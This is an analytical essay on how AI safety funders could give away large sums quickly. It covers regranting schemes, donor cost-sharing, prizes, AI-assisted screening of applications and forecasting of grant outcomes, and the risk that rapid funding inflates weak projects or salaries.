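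Donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, suppose Ana is giving $3 million and Ben is giving $1 million. Ana wants a lab to receive up to $200,000, and Ben wants it to receive up to $300,000. They split the first $200,000 three to one, so Ana pays $150,000 and Ben pays $50,000. Ben then pays the remaining $100,000 alone. The lab receives $300,000, and each donor has paid $150,000 plus fees.

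Without such a rule, both donors would have reason to wait. If Ana gave her $200,000 first, Ben would need to add only $100,000. If Ben gave $300,000 first, Ana could keep her money for something else. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* calls this a general problem in nonprofit funding, where everyone would rather give last.

The rule works only if donors are honest about what they want. Ana could leave the lab off her list, let Ben pay the full $300,000 and spend her $150,000 elsewhere. Habryka said SFF's recommenders may be similarly tempted to rank an organization low because they expect others to support it. He relies on donors to notice this when they read the recommenders' reasoning.

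Donors pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, with discounts for very large givers. The platform keeps 3 percent, and evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, which is slightly more per dollar than Coefficient Giving would pay for an investigator's salary. Part-time evaluators are therefore not especially cheap, though donors pay them only for money that goes through them.

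The fee pays evaluators more for recommending larger grants. Habryka believes many of the most effective grants are small, but an evaluator earns only $200 for recommending a $10,000 grant. Recommending an extra $500,000 for a well-known organization earns $10,000 and may take less work. Evaluators also have a financial reason to recommend projects that donors already like. A fixed salary would not create these incentives, though a good evaluator may resist them and donors can read the evaluations for signs of their influence.

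Habryka expected the opening round to distribute $15–25 million. The platform later forecast $45 million, which would give its evaluators up to $900,000 to share. It had decided the grants by November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, had taken part in SFF's process four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though he stood to earn part of the evaluators' fee.

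The platform has its own form of regranting for projects that can't wait. A donor can give somebody a budget to spend immediately and decide how much review to require. If this "direct grantor" gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor loses money only on projects that the round rejects, and donors may choose to repay part of it for projects that were nearly funded.

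### Two smaller models

The service grantmaking.ai launched a $1 million round on June 29, 2026, offering $5,000 to $50,000 per successful application. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, said that one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, had supplied the money and that three part-time reviewers would make decisions by July 28. Most of each application was public, and anyone could comment. The organizers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

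Public comments let funders find people with good judgment before trusting them with money, but commenters can influence each other. One reader worried that reviewers would give too much weight to the earliest comments or to well-known names, and suggested collecting their first impressions in private. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round.

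AISTOF has taken a simpler approach, with about one full-time worker. JueYan Zhang, who used to manage investments at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. If it gives away the $40 million expected for 2026, it will grant about three times as much per person as Coefficient Giving's grant staff did in 2025. A grantmaker who doesn't need a committee's approval can act very quickly, but it is also less likely that someone will object to a mistake before the money goes out.

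### What regrantors know

The best argument for regranting is that regrantors have already done much of the investigating through their own work. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, gave Forethought $100,000 through Manifund because its work had suggested several new areas of research to him. He didn't need to ask other people whether the work was useful, while a foundation investigator might have needed several interviews to find out and would still have had to decide whom to believe.

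Habryka takes this argument further. He told Chen he doesn't think professional grantmaking benefits from specialization, because full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. He thinks Open Philanthropy avoided this for a while because many of its grantmakers also did research and published their ideas.

Part-time work probably suits people who act only when they come across something good much better than it suits a funder that has promised to answer hundreds of applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers had to answer everyone who applied, and they left applicants waiting for weeks. Regrantors have no such duty, so when half of the Future Fund's regrantors did nothing, no applicant was left waiting as a result.

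Regrantors can also act quickly enough to change someone's plans. A Future Fund regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, about the treaty banning biological weapons, then contacted him and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach took it instead of a pending job at a law firm. Coefficient Giving's usual investigation takes one to three months, and by then he would probably have had to accept the job.

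Having many decision-makers also helps unusual projects. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, two of whom said it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Leech said that Apart Research, which received $115,000 through regranting, struggled to get money from institutions, as did three of the four comparable groups he named.

### Friends, repeated checks and rejected projects

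A project may be unable to get money from the usual funders because they have the wrong priorities, or because they know something bad about it, as Luke Muehlhauser said of some SFF grantees. Regrantors often don't have that information. Nanda considered this problem when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk. He concluded that other funders had overlooked the fellowship.

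The risk of funding a harmful project grows with the number of people who can approve a grant on their own. Suppose ten regrantors independently assess a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will fund it. Requiring two of them to agree would cut that to 26 percent. The requirement would have a fairly small effect on a good but unusual project that each regrantor has a 30 percent chance of appreciating, lowering its chance of being funded from 97 percent to 85 percent.

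Real regrantors talk to each other, so their mistakes are less independent than in this example. It still suggests that a second opinion is worth having when a project could do serious harm. The Future Fund's staff provided one, though they said they had seen few proposals they would call harmful and might have rejected some good ones out of caution. Lightcone Commons instead relies on open argument among its evaluators, and a donor who isn't persuaded by the objections can still fund the project.

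Regrantors also tend to fund people they know. The Future Fund allowed this if regrantors disclosed any conflict of interest. When it announced the program, a donor who already made similar grants commented that a ban on funding people they knew would have blocked several of their most promising ones. The social knowledge that makes a regrantor useful is therefore hard to separate from favoritism.

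Some people think the program handled this badly. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (November 2026) reported hearing that groups of friends had begun to perform for regrantors. Young had also heard at least one story of a regrantor choosing grantees they found attractive. These reports are second-hand and name nobody. Chen replied that the major errors were failures to act, not bad grants. He respected the reasons for keeping the regrantors' names private but suspected that the secrecy hadn't really worked.

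Publishing regrantors' names makes conflicts of interest easier to see. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000 on Manifund, she noted that her employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Readers can weigh her reasons with that in mind. But anyone who wants money also knows whom to impress, which the Future Fund was trying to avoid.

When several regrantors support the same project, they may repeat the same checks. In March 2026, four of Manifund's regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI systems. If each examined it separately, $40,000 in grants took four investigations. If three of them mostly trusted the fourth, they saved time, but their four endorsements provided little more evidence than one. Lightcone Commons reduces duplicated work by letting evaluators read each other's work, though this also makes their judgments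 less independent.

Follow-up on regrants varies more than critics sometimes assume. The Future Fund left regrantors to deal with their grantees and offered little help beyond making the payments. Grantees in the grantmaking.ai round must post brief public updates every quarter. At Manifund, Becker paid the explainer site AI Digest $72,000 in four installments over six months, so he had several chances to stop. He also published an updated opinion of Lyptus Research, though he said it relied heavily on his colleagues' views. None of this amounts to a foundation's regular six-month review, but few funders would put that much effort into a $5,000 grant.

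### Whose hours these schemes use

Regranting looks very efficient if one counts only the funder's employees. The Future Fund's regrantors made 168 grants. If each grant took 20 hours to find and check, the regrantors did almost two years of full-time work that no count of the fund's staff includes. Such counts also omit donors' time. Habryka advises donors who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, and those who want to choose every grant themselves to expect to spend about 50.

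Much of this time comes from people the field can hardly spare, including the heads of MATS and Apollo Research. The schemes also share evaluators, so each new one adds less capacity than its list of names suggests. For example, all three reviewers for grantmaking.ai (Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch) were already regrantors at Manifund.

Regranting can still add to total grantmaking capacity. An hour from somebody who already knows a project may replace a week of work by an investigator who doesn't. Pay can also bring in researchers who would never leave their jobs to become grantmakers. But if regrantors have to study unfamiliar projects from scratch, they are doing the same work as an investigator, only part-time.

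Manifund's regrantors have done a lot for people who need $5,000 or $50,000 and almost nothing to help large funders spend their money. Their 146 grants would keep about 20 investigators busy for a year at Coefficient Giving's average rate of seven or eight grants per person. But the grants totaled $2 million, which one investigator would move in about eight weeks at Coefficient Giving's average of $13 million per person per year. A bigger program could do more, as the Future Fund showed, though most of the money the Future Fund moved also went into a few large grants.

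### Regrantors as founders' scouts

Regrantors can do a modest kind of active grantmaking by noticing a promising person, encouraging them to attempt something and paying for the first few months. The Future Fund's staff reported that regrantors were getting new projects started and that the founders looked impressive, but they thought it was too early to say whether the projects would succeed. One regrantor told them that the first grant had led somebody from the startup world to found a nonprofit. Lightcone Commons' direct grantors could do the same between rounds, since a founder with a little money can begin before anybody evaluates a full proposal.

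Building an organization to fill a particular gap is much harder for a part-time regrantor. A regrantor with $50,000 can't promise a founder several years of support, and a busy researcher is unlikely to have hundreds of hours to search for one.

Lightcone Commons' evaluator fee also discourages such work. If renewing a $2 million grant takes 40 hours and founding a $2 million organization takes 400, as in the earlier example, the evaluator earns $1,000 an hour for the renewal and $100 an hour for the new organization. The Future Fund's scheme dealt with this somewhat better, because regrantors could earn more when the fund later supported a project they had started.

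Even the Future Fund didn't expect regrantors to do all of this work. In the update that praised regrantors, its staff said they had begun planning and recruiting for a startup of their own, and wanted to test ways of recruiting founders for other projects they hoped to see.

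## Prizes, standard calls and AI-assisted review

Regranting brings in more people to choose grants, but somebody still has to investigate each one. Other methods are meant to reduce the investigation time per dollar granted. A funder can ask applicants for less information, offer everyone the same terms, pay only for results, or use AI for some of the reading.

| Method | What the funder specifies | What applicants do | What staff still judge |
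|---|---|---|---|
| Short first-stage call | Topics, grant sizes and dates | Write for about an hour, then more if staff are interested | Which ideas deserve a closer look, then the full proposal |
| Compute credits | Research directions and a maximum | Describe an experiment | Whether the research is useful and safe |
| Separate searches for ideas and leaders | A problem area | Propose a project, or offer to run someone else's | Whether the plan is good and whether the leader suits it |
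| Prize | A result and a sum of money | Do the work at their own expense | Whether an entry meets the terms |
| Advance market commitment | A product, a price and a quantity | Develop and sell the product | Whether the product meets the standard |

### Short applications and fixed terms

In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic invited proposals on how "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and Canada could help make AI safer. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the call that Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Anyone who already had an idea could finish the first application in under an hour. The funders expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

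Suppose 400 people apply to a call that starts with a short form. Staff spend 15 minutes on each form, ten hours on each of the 60 applications that look promising, and 40 more hours on each of the 20 they fund, for a total of 1,500 hours. If all 400 had sent full proposals that took two hours each to read, the total would have been 2,200 hours. The short form saves about a third of the work, but the later stages still take 1,400 hours. Open Philanthropy's AI governance call also began with a one-hour form, and strong applications still overwhelmed its staff in 2024.

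Easy applications also attract more applicants, especially now that AI can write them. Applications to 12 research funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (Times Higher Education, 2026). In the example, 57 percent more applicants would add only 57 hours if staff still took 60 forward, but choosing the right 60 is a harder problem. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study of American grant proposals that linked language model use to more generic ideas, which often repeated earlier projects.

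An open call also reaches only people who are looking for one. *Industrializing a small field* argues that AI safety funders rely too much on application forms and will not be able to spend the coming money that way. It recommends finding people who work on closely related problems and asking what they would need in order to switch to AI safety. This kind of active grantmaking takes the most staff time per dollar.

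Fixed terms save time on negotiation. The startup accelerator Y Combinator offers every company it accepts the same $500,000 deal, and has funded more than 5,000 companies. It can check companies lightly because the returns from a few great successes cover the losses from many failures. An AI safety funder earns nothing back from its successes, and a bad project may do harm beyond the money it wastes.

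Compute credits are a simple kind of fixed offer. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab provides up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on models with public weights. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training. Credits probably need less financial checking than cash, because researchers can spend them only on Tinker. But researchers can't use them for salaries, and giving away $1 billion would take 20,000 grants of the maximum size.

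### Judging ideas separately from people

An ordinary applicant has to notice a gap, design a project to fill it and be able to run it. Someone who can do only one of these may never apply. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, therefore accepts ideas from people who don't want to carry them out. In its Launch Sequence, staff help turn a selected idea into a plan, publish the plan, introduce the proposer to funders and help look for someone to lead the project. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each shorter idea. Atlas Computing has instead advertised for full-time staff to find and plan neglected projects.

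Ideas seem fairly cheap to collect. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favor of prizes, reports that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each ran an ideas contest for about $100,000. One received 150 good submissions and the other 49.

Once a plan exists, a funder can compare several possible leaders for it, and other funders can use it too. This saves repeated work, but somebody still has to develop the plan and find a leader. Luke Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving already had dozens of projects that it wanted someone to start, so more ideas would not have solved its main problem, which was finding leaders. The method would help most if publishing the plans attracted leaders whom the team's own searches had missed.

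### The argument for prizes

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, distinguishes between push funding, such as grants, which pays for work whether or not it succeeds, and pull funding, such as prizes and advance market commitments, which pays for verified results. Pull funding works well when a funder knows what it wants but not who can best provide it.

In 2026, advocates of pull funding argued that hiring more grantmakers would not be enough to handle the money expected from AI company shareholders. Under the throughput formula, a funder that wants to give ten times as much needs ten times as many investigator hours, unless it makes larger grants or checks them faster. But a funder can raise a prize from $10 million to $100 million without investigating anyone or even knowing that the eventual winning team exists.

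The best precedent for spending on this scale is an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children. In 2007, the Gates Foundation and five governments pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of early doses for poor countries if a vaccine met set standards. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

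Large drug companies already had suitable vaccines in late development and the money to build more factories. AI safety has no comparable industry. *Pulling on AI safety with money* acknowledges that earlier pull funding either offered less than $200 million or drew on a huge existing industry.

### Which results a funder could pay for

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thought the most promising targets were tools for checking how data centers use their chips. A funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data center run AI models but not train them, specifying the cost and performance in advance. Engineers could test the devices.

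Some research on controlling AI might also suit a prize. For example, a team could win by building a weak model that catches a stronger model's harmful actions with a required level of reliability and a limited amount of computing. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. Delaney warned that interpretability changes quickly, so a prize for one approach might be irrelevant a year later.

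Delaney doubted that anyone could write a detailed technical test for whether alignment had been solved. A panel of experts could decide instead, but teams might then work on impressing the panel. Policy suits prizes even less, because recognizing a good policy idea can be harder than having one. Many of the gaps that worry Muehlhauser's team are in policy, though the treaty-verification tools he wants would fit the category Delaney considered strongest for prizes.

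A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* also objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI may already be able to work on those that do. If so, a funder might get the same result more cheaply by paying for computing. The author suggested formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has certain properties, as a possible target.

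### Who pays before anyone wins

A team competing for a prize still has to pay its researchers, perhaps for years. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes that investors fund promising teams in exchange for equity. If five equally good teams each need $1.5 million to compete for $10 million, an investor who backs them all spends $7.5 million and shares the $10 million prize with the winning team. That could be profitable, whereas a small nonprofit that funds its own attempt has a four-in-five chance of losing its $1.5 million.

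Investors must also trust the funder to pay years later. Delaney recommended holding the money in a reputable organization with very little risk of bankruptcy, which matters because people in AI safety remember FTX's collapse.

The British research agency ARIA offers teams £2.5–3.5 million each upfront to develop cybersecurity products, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI then helps verify the products, and human testers try to break into them. Teams don't need investors, but ARIA has to choose them before it knows who will succeed, so this approach saves much less investigation than a prize would.

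A contest also uses more researchers. In the example, five teams work on a problem that one of them will solve, and they have reason to hide their progress from each other. Delaney suggested smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that teams share those results. If the competitors already work in AI safety, a prize saves grantmakers' time but uses up the time of researchers, who are also scarce. The trade-off is much better if the prize attracts outsiders. When the American military research agency DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a self-driving car that could cross a desert, every entrant failed. Five vehicles finished the 2005 course, and leaders of two university teams later helped start Google's self-driving car project.

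Delaney saw an advantage in paying late, because a donor whose investments grow quickly could offer a larger prize. A commenter replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the competitors do. If everyone can double their money in a year, $2 million next year is worth no more to competitors than $1 million today.

### The labor behind a prize

Before the vaccine commitment, the Center for Global Development brought together senior specialists in law, biology and development to plan how it could work. *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude that the planning cost $1–2 million. The midpoint, $1.5 million, is 0.1 percent of the $1.5 billion commitment but would be 15 percent of a $10 million prize. An investigator's salary adds about 1.5 percent to the cost of Coefficient Giving's grants. If every prize needed that much planning,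 only prizes above about $100 million would have proportionally lower staff costs than those grants, even before counting the judges' time.

Judging can be difficult even when the goal seems clear. XPRIZE, which organizes large technology prizes, is running a contest in which teams must desalinate 100,000 liters of water a day for a month to reach the final. The volume is easy to measure, but judges also have to compare the finalists' sustainability. In an earlier contest, XPRIZE changed the rules midway, and many competitors left. It then awarded no grand prize, although several teams had met the objective criteria.

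One commenter on Delaney's essay proposed prizes without technical targets. Juries would award 100 prizes of $10 million each for making things go well in the ten years from 2027. They would judge each year ten times, at delays of one to ten years, and award one prize each time. If five jurors spent two weeks on each prize, they would need 40,000 hours to give away $1 billion. Coefficient Giving would need about 90,000 hours to give away the same amount, at its 2025 average grant size and about 160 hours per grant. The juries would need far fewer hours, but the jurors would probably have to be very senior, and the last payment would come in year 20.

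### Screening applications with AI

Some funders outside AI safety already use language models to reject weak applications. Science|Business reported that Spain's La Caixa Foundation used one to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and that two human reviewers checked the rejections. In AI safety, MATS has screened applicants with language models, and SFF includes an AI recommender in its rounds.

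CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, used AI to reject half the proposals in one call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics objected, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026), so it lost most of the time it had hoped to save.

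The size of the cut matters because AI scores can be rough. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

If scores follow a bell curve, using a tool of that quality to reject the bottom half of proposals would discard almost a third of those that reviewers would put in their top tenth. Using it to reject only the bottom sixth would discard about 7 percent of them.

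Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. In the same study, individual reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24 with each other and 0.19 with the model's. Members of the final panels agreed much more with each other (0.38) than with the model (0.14). The models were small enough to run offline and saw only two sections of each application, so stronger models with the full text would probably do better. Thelwall and colleagues thought AI might help find the weakest proposals or replace one early reviewer, but not the final panel.

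AI may be safer for checking simple requirements. Wagh and Hanna, in *The future of grant making*, reported that a screening system based on GPT-4 was most reliable on objective criteria. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal or to summarize it as a substitute for reading it, even on their own computers. They may use it to polish their writing or look up the subject.

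Measured savings from AI screening are hard to find. Thelwall and colleagues measured agreement but not hours saved. Two of them, Petr Knoth and Francesco Osborne, also work on a project that set out to measure AI's effect on reviewers' workload, with results due by October 2026, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*.

The British public funder UKRI aims to at least halve its processing times by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). It has also tried asking applicants to review each other's proposals, which shifts the work to them. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science* describes one fellowship program in which each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals. If 100 applicants each spent two hours on each of nine proposals,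 they would work 1,800 hours, or about one investigator's working year.

### Forecasting what a grant will achieve

AI can also research organizations and estimate what a donation would change. In summer 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch spent $57, or about $3 per organization, examining 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, its system ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and estimated the chance that outsiders would publicly support the new work or make documented use of it by the end of 2028.

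| Organization | Outcome | No donation | Partial donation | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers outside the US back its campaigns | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) |
| Apart Research | Two outside groups build on or cite its research | 37% | 47% ($200,000) | 59% ($820,000) |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its tools for proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47 million) |
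| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150,000) | 49% ($589,000) |

The forecaster tries to isolate the donation's effect by comparing what would happen with and without it, including how other donors might respond. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, explains that this comparison is needed since a funded project may succeed because donors chose well, not because they gave it money.

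The partial amounts give a rough estimate of an organization's room for more funding. For ControlAI, the first $250,000 adds 15 percentage points and the next $750,000 adds only 16. But the numbers can't be used to rank the organizations, because a lawmaker's signature and a new research tool are worth different amounts.

FutureSearch had confirmed that all 18 proposals were open, but its forecaster then found that Timaeus had merged into Resolution, the research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. FutureSearch published this with the forecast. A donor who looked only at the list could have mistaken Timaeus for a small group still waiting for money.

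FutureSearch compared its forecasts for three proposals with those of Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent. Claude Code accepted ControlAI's count of its supporters and gave ControlAI a 55 percent chance of success without a donation. It also treated an evaluation as independent although some of its authors had ties to ControlAI. But Claude Code found useful evidence about the GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch's system had missed, including the chief executive's place on an EU scientific panel. It gave the lab a 28 percent chance of success, compared with FutureSearch's 11 percent.

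Nobody can score these forecasts fully until the end of 2028. FutureSearch, which sells the tool, says its forecaster has beaten leading general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions. It also warns that the system didn't contact applicants and may give too little attention to warning signs that barely affect the forecast. An investigator would still have to check the leadership, talk to references and help improve the plan.

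FutureSearch did not measure how much staff time its forecasts save. If they saved ten of the roughly 160 hours spent on each Coefficient Giving grant, an investigator could handle about 7 percent more grants a year.

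## Whether rapid funding inflates weak projects

Larger grants, shorter investigations, outside evaluators and better software all let funders give money faster. That helps only if the projects they fund are still good. Faster funding could lower project quality in at least six ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| What may happen | Why the money does less good | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
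| The funding bar falls | The funder has used up its best options | Grants just above the new bar achieve less than grants just above the old one |
| Pay rises | Organizations bid for the same people | The cost per researcher rises much faster than the number of researchers |
| Applicants adapt to funders | Skill at winning grants counts for more than skill at the work | Funders' ratings of applications predict results less well than before |
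| Rejected projects find a faster funder | One funder pays for what others turned down for good reasons | Projects with an earlier rejection do worse than the same funder's other grants |
| Growth distracts strong teams | Leaders spend their time hiring and managing | An organization's work gets worse after a large grant, while similar organizations' work doesn't |
| The money stops | Organizations close or lay off people they have just trained | Good and bad projects close together soon after funding falls |

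AI safety funders have published very little evidence of these kinds. The field has had one short boom, in 2022, and there are better studies of other fields that received a lot of money at once.

### A lower bar or worse judgment

A funder with more money should make some grants that it would once have rejected. When Coefficient Giving halved its funding threshold in 2026, it was willing to make grants that do half as much good per dollar as the weakest it had made before. The grants it would have made anyway are no worse, and the extra ones are still worth making if the funder has judged them correctly and has no better use for the money later.

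Outsiders can rarely see a funder's weakest grants, but in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published fictionalized versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. It said that more donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. This suggests that quality fell only gradually below its bar, although the fund was asking for donations when it said so. The fund also gave away only a few million dollars a year, so the projects funded by the next hundred million dollars could be much worse than those funded by the next million.

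A funder's judgment may also deteriorate without anyone noticing. In 2026, some writers in effective altruism warned that after a windfall, funders would first lose their ability to tell good projects from merely plausible ones. They expected hurried funders to copy each other's choices, prefer polished proposals to strange ones, and repeat mistakes because they hadn't recorded the reasons for their decisions. They also expected promising founders to spend their time talking to donors.

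These were predictions, but *Closing the LTFF* (2026), which announced the end of the fund, raises a related worry from an experienced grantmaker. The manager who wrote it thought that to distribute billions of dollars well, the field needed to get better at noticing important considerations that others had missed, and that this was more urgent than adding "evaluator hours". The manager also doubted that full-time grantmaking taught this skill. If that is right, a funder could hire many more investigators and still make worse grants. Coefficient Giving says the impact per dollar of its technical grants held steady as they more than tripled, but it was assessing its own work.

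### The boom of 2022

The FTX Future Fund hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, its first year. Its open call rejected about 96 percent of applications, but the amount of new money still led to a debate about who was seeking it and why.

In April 2022, CitizenTen's *The Vultures Are Circling* described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. CitizenTen had also heard of chat groups devoted to gaming the application process, and pointed to a fellowship that offered $50,000 with no conditions. A month later, Kuhn (2022) argued in *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics* that the greatest danger was attracting people who didn't share the movement's values and saw it as a source of easy money.

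Other critics worried more about sincere people. One had met several organizers who weren't convinced by the movement's focus on the far future but went along with it because money was available. Kuhn distinguished this motivated thinking from the harm insincere people do by interfering with a community's ability to share honest information. Funders need different safeguards for each, because references and past work may expose a fraud, but someone who has talked themselves into a funder's opinions will pass most checks.

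Another participant in the debate expected the problem to grow with the sums involved, and thought that within five years somebody might work full-time on getting money or status from the movement's leaders. For comparison, the participant had asked academics in competitive fields how much of their lunchtime conversation was about impressing grant and tenure committees, and they typically answered about half.

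All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody has published a count of grantees who misled the Future Fund, or compared its grantees' later work with that of people funded in calmer years. The Future Fund's staff thought well of most of their regrants, but they made that judgment before many projects had time to fail.

In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) wrote that the movement had only begun to discuss its new wealth when FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the money vanished, and that donations from AI company employees had made the discussion relevant again. jenn thought more money for effective charities was straightforwardly good, but worried about whom it would attract and whom it would drive away.

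Grantees lost their funding in the collapse because their donor had failed, whatever the quality of their work, so a project's closure in 2023 is poor evidence that it was weak. The collapse also hurt people who had left secure jobs to start AI safety projects, since they now faced a higher funding bar than before the boom. In 2026, a commenter who remembered the episode guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made harmful career decisions that were hard to reverse.

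### Projects that other funders turned down

A project that careful funders have rejected can still get money from someone who vets it less thoroughly. Economists call this adverse selection, and it becomes more likely as new donors enter a field. An LTFF manager listed anonymized examples of projects that the fund or another established grantmaker had turned down, and other funders later supported many of them.

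In one case, an academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told the manager that it was already common. Another applicant had received an earlier research grant but had produced no results and given no explanation. In a third case, a different funder privately reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. The manager also looked into a fourth applicant and found enough concerns about integrity to rule out a grant.

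Some donors made the problem worse by funding projects that, they said, they were confident the LTFF would fund more slowly. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

An invented example shows how much an earlier rejection can matter. Of 100 projects, 30 are good. The first funder accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the weak ones, so it funds 24 good projects and seven weak ones. That leaves six good projects and 63 weak ones. If a second funder judges these just as accurately, it will fund about five good projects and six weak ones. More than three-quarters of the first funder's grants go to good projects, compared with fewer than half of the second's.

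The second funder can't easily find out why the first one refused. The reasons may depend on confidential information, and publishing them would embarrass applicants and discourage others from applying. A rejection can also be mistaken, or have nothing to do with quality. The LTFF manager acknowledged that most rejected projects seemed unlikely to achieve enough for their cost. The manager also described looking into some mild concerns about an applicant, then learning that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant. As far as the manager could tell, none of the concerns came true.

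The manager chose these cases partly because they illustrated possible harm, so they don't show how common such projects are. Funders could find out by giving their past rejections to a trusted third party, which could compare the outcomes of rejected projects that other funders later supported with the outcomes of those funders' other grants. Until then, a new donor can at least ask applicants who has rejected them and ask those funders whether to be concerned.

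### Higher pay for the same work

Extra funding can also raise salaries rather than increase the amount of research, because most research money pays salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data on wages and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defense. Estimates that ignored this effect might overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30 to 50 percent. Firms without government money also had to pay more for scientists, which reduced their own research.

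*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about Goolsbee's work, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get similar raises. Their work had little to do with defense, so this makes it less likely that pay was rising for engineers in general.

More recent evidence also suggests that researchers respond slowly to money. *Defensive Hiring* matches American patents from 1970 to 2019 with stock prices to estimate the payoff from inventing in each field. A 1 percent increase in the payoff attracted only 0.14 percent more inventors over the whole period, with 0.17 percent before 1996 and 0.07 percent afterward.

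If the number of AI safety researchers responded to pay this weakly, doubling the field's payroll would raise salaries by about 84 percent and the workforce by only 9 percent. If each 1 percent increase in pay instead attracted 2 percent more people, the same payroll increase would raise salaries by 26 percent and the workforce by 59 percent.

For junior staff, AI safety is probably closer to the second case. A small field can recruit from the much larger population of machine learning researchers, whereas a whole country has to train new physicists. The AI safety workforce also grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, which would be unlikely if few people could move into it. Goolsbee's warning applies more strongly to the senior researchers whom both nonprofits and AI companies want. Funders could check this by tracking the pay and number of research leads across their grantees.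 If pay rose by half while the number hardly changed, much of the money would be raising pay without adding research. Groups without a rich funder would also suffer, because they would have to match the higher salaries.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76 percent increase after adjusting for consumer prices. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6 percent below its 2004 level after inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined the effects on researchers. The table shows new applications for the NIH's standard research grant.

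| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Success rate on first submission | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $383,000 |

During the boom, applications rose about as fast as awards, so the success rate hardly changed. When money tightened, researchers who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. Each award took an average of 2.1 submissions in 2007, up from 1.7 in 2003, which left scientists less time for research and gave reviewers more to read. Scarce funding can therefore encourage people to adapt to funders, as plentiful funding can.

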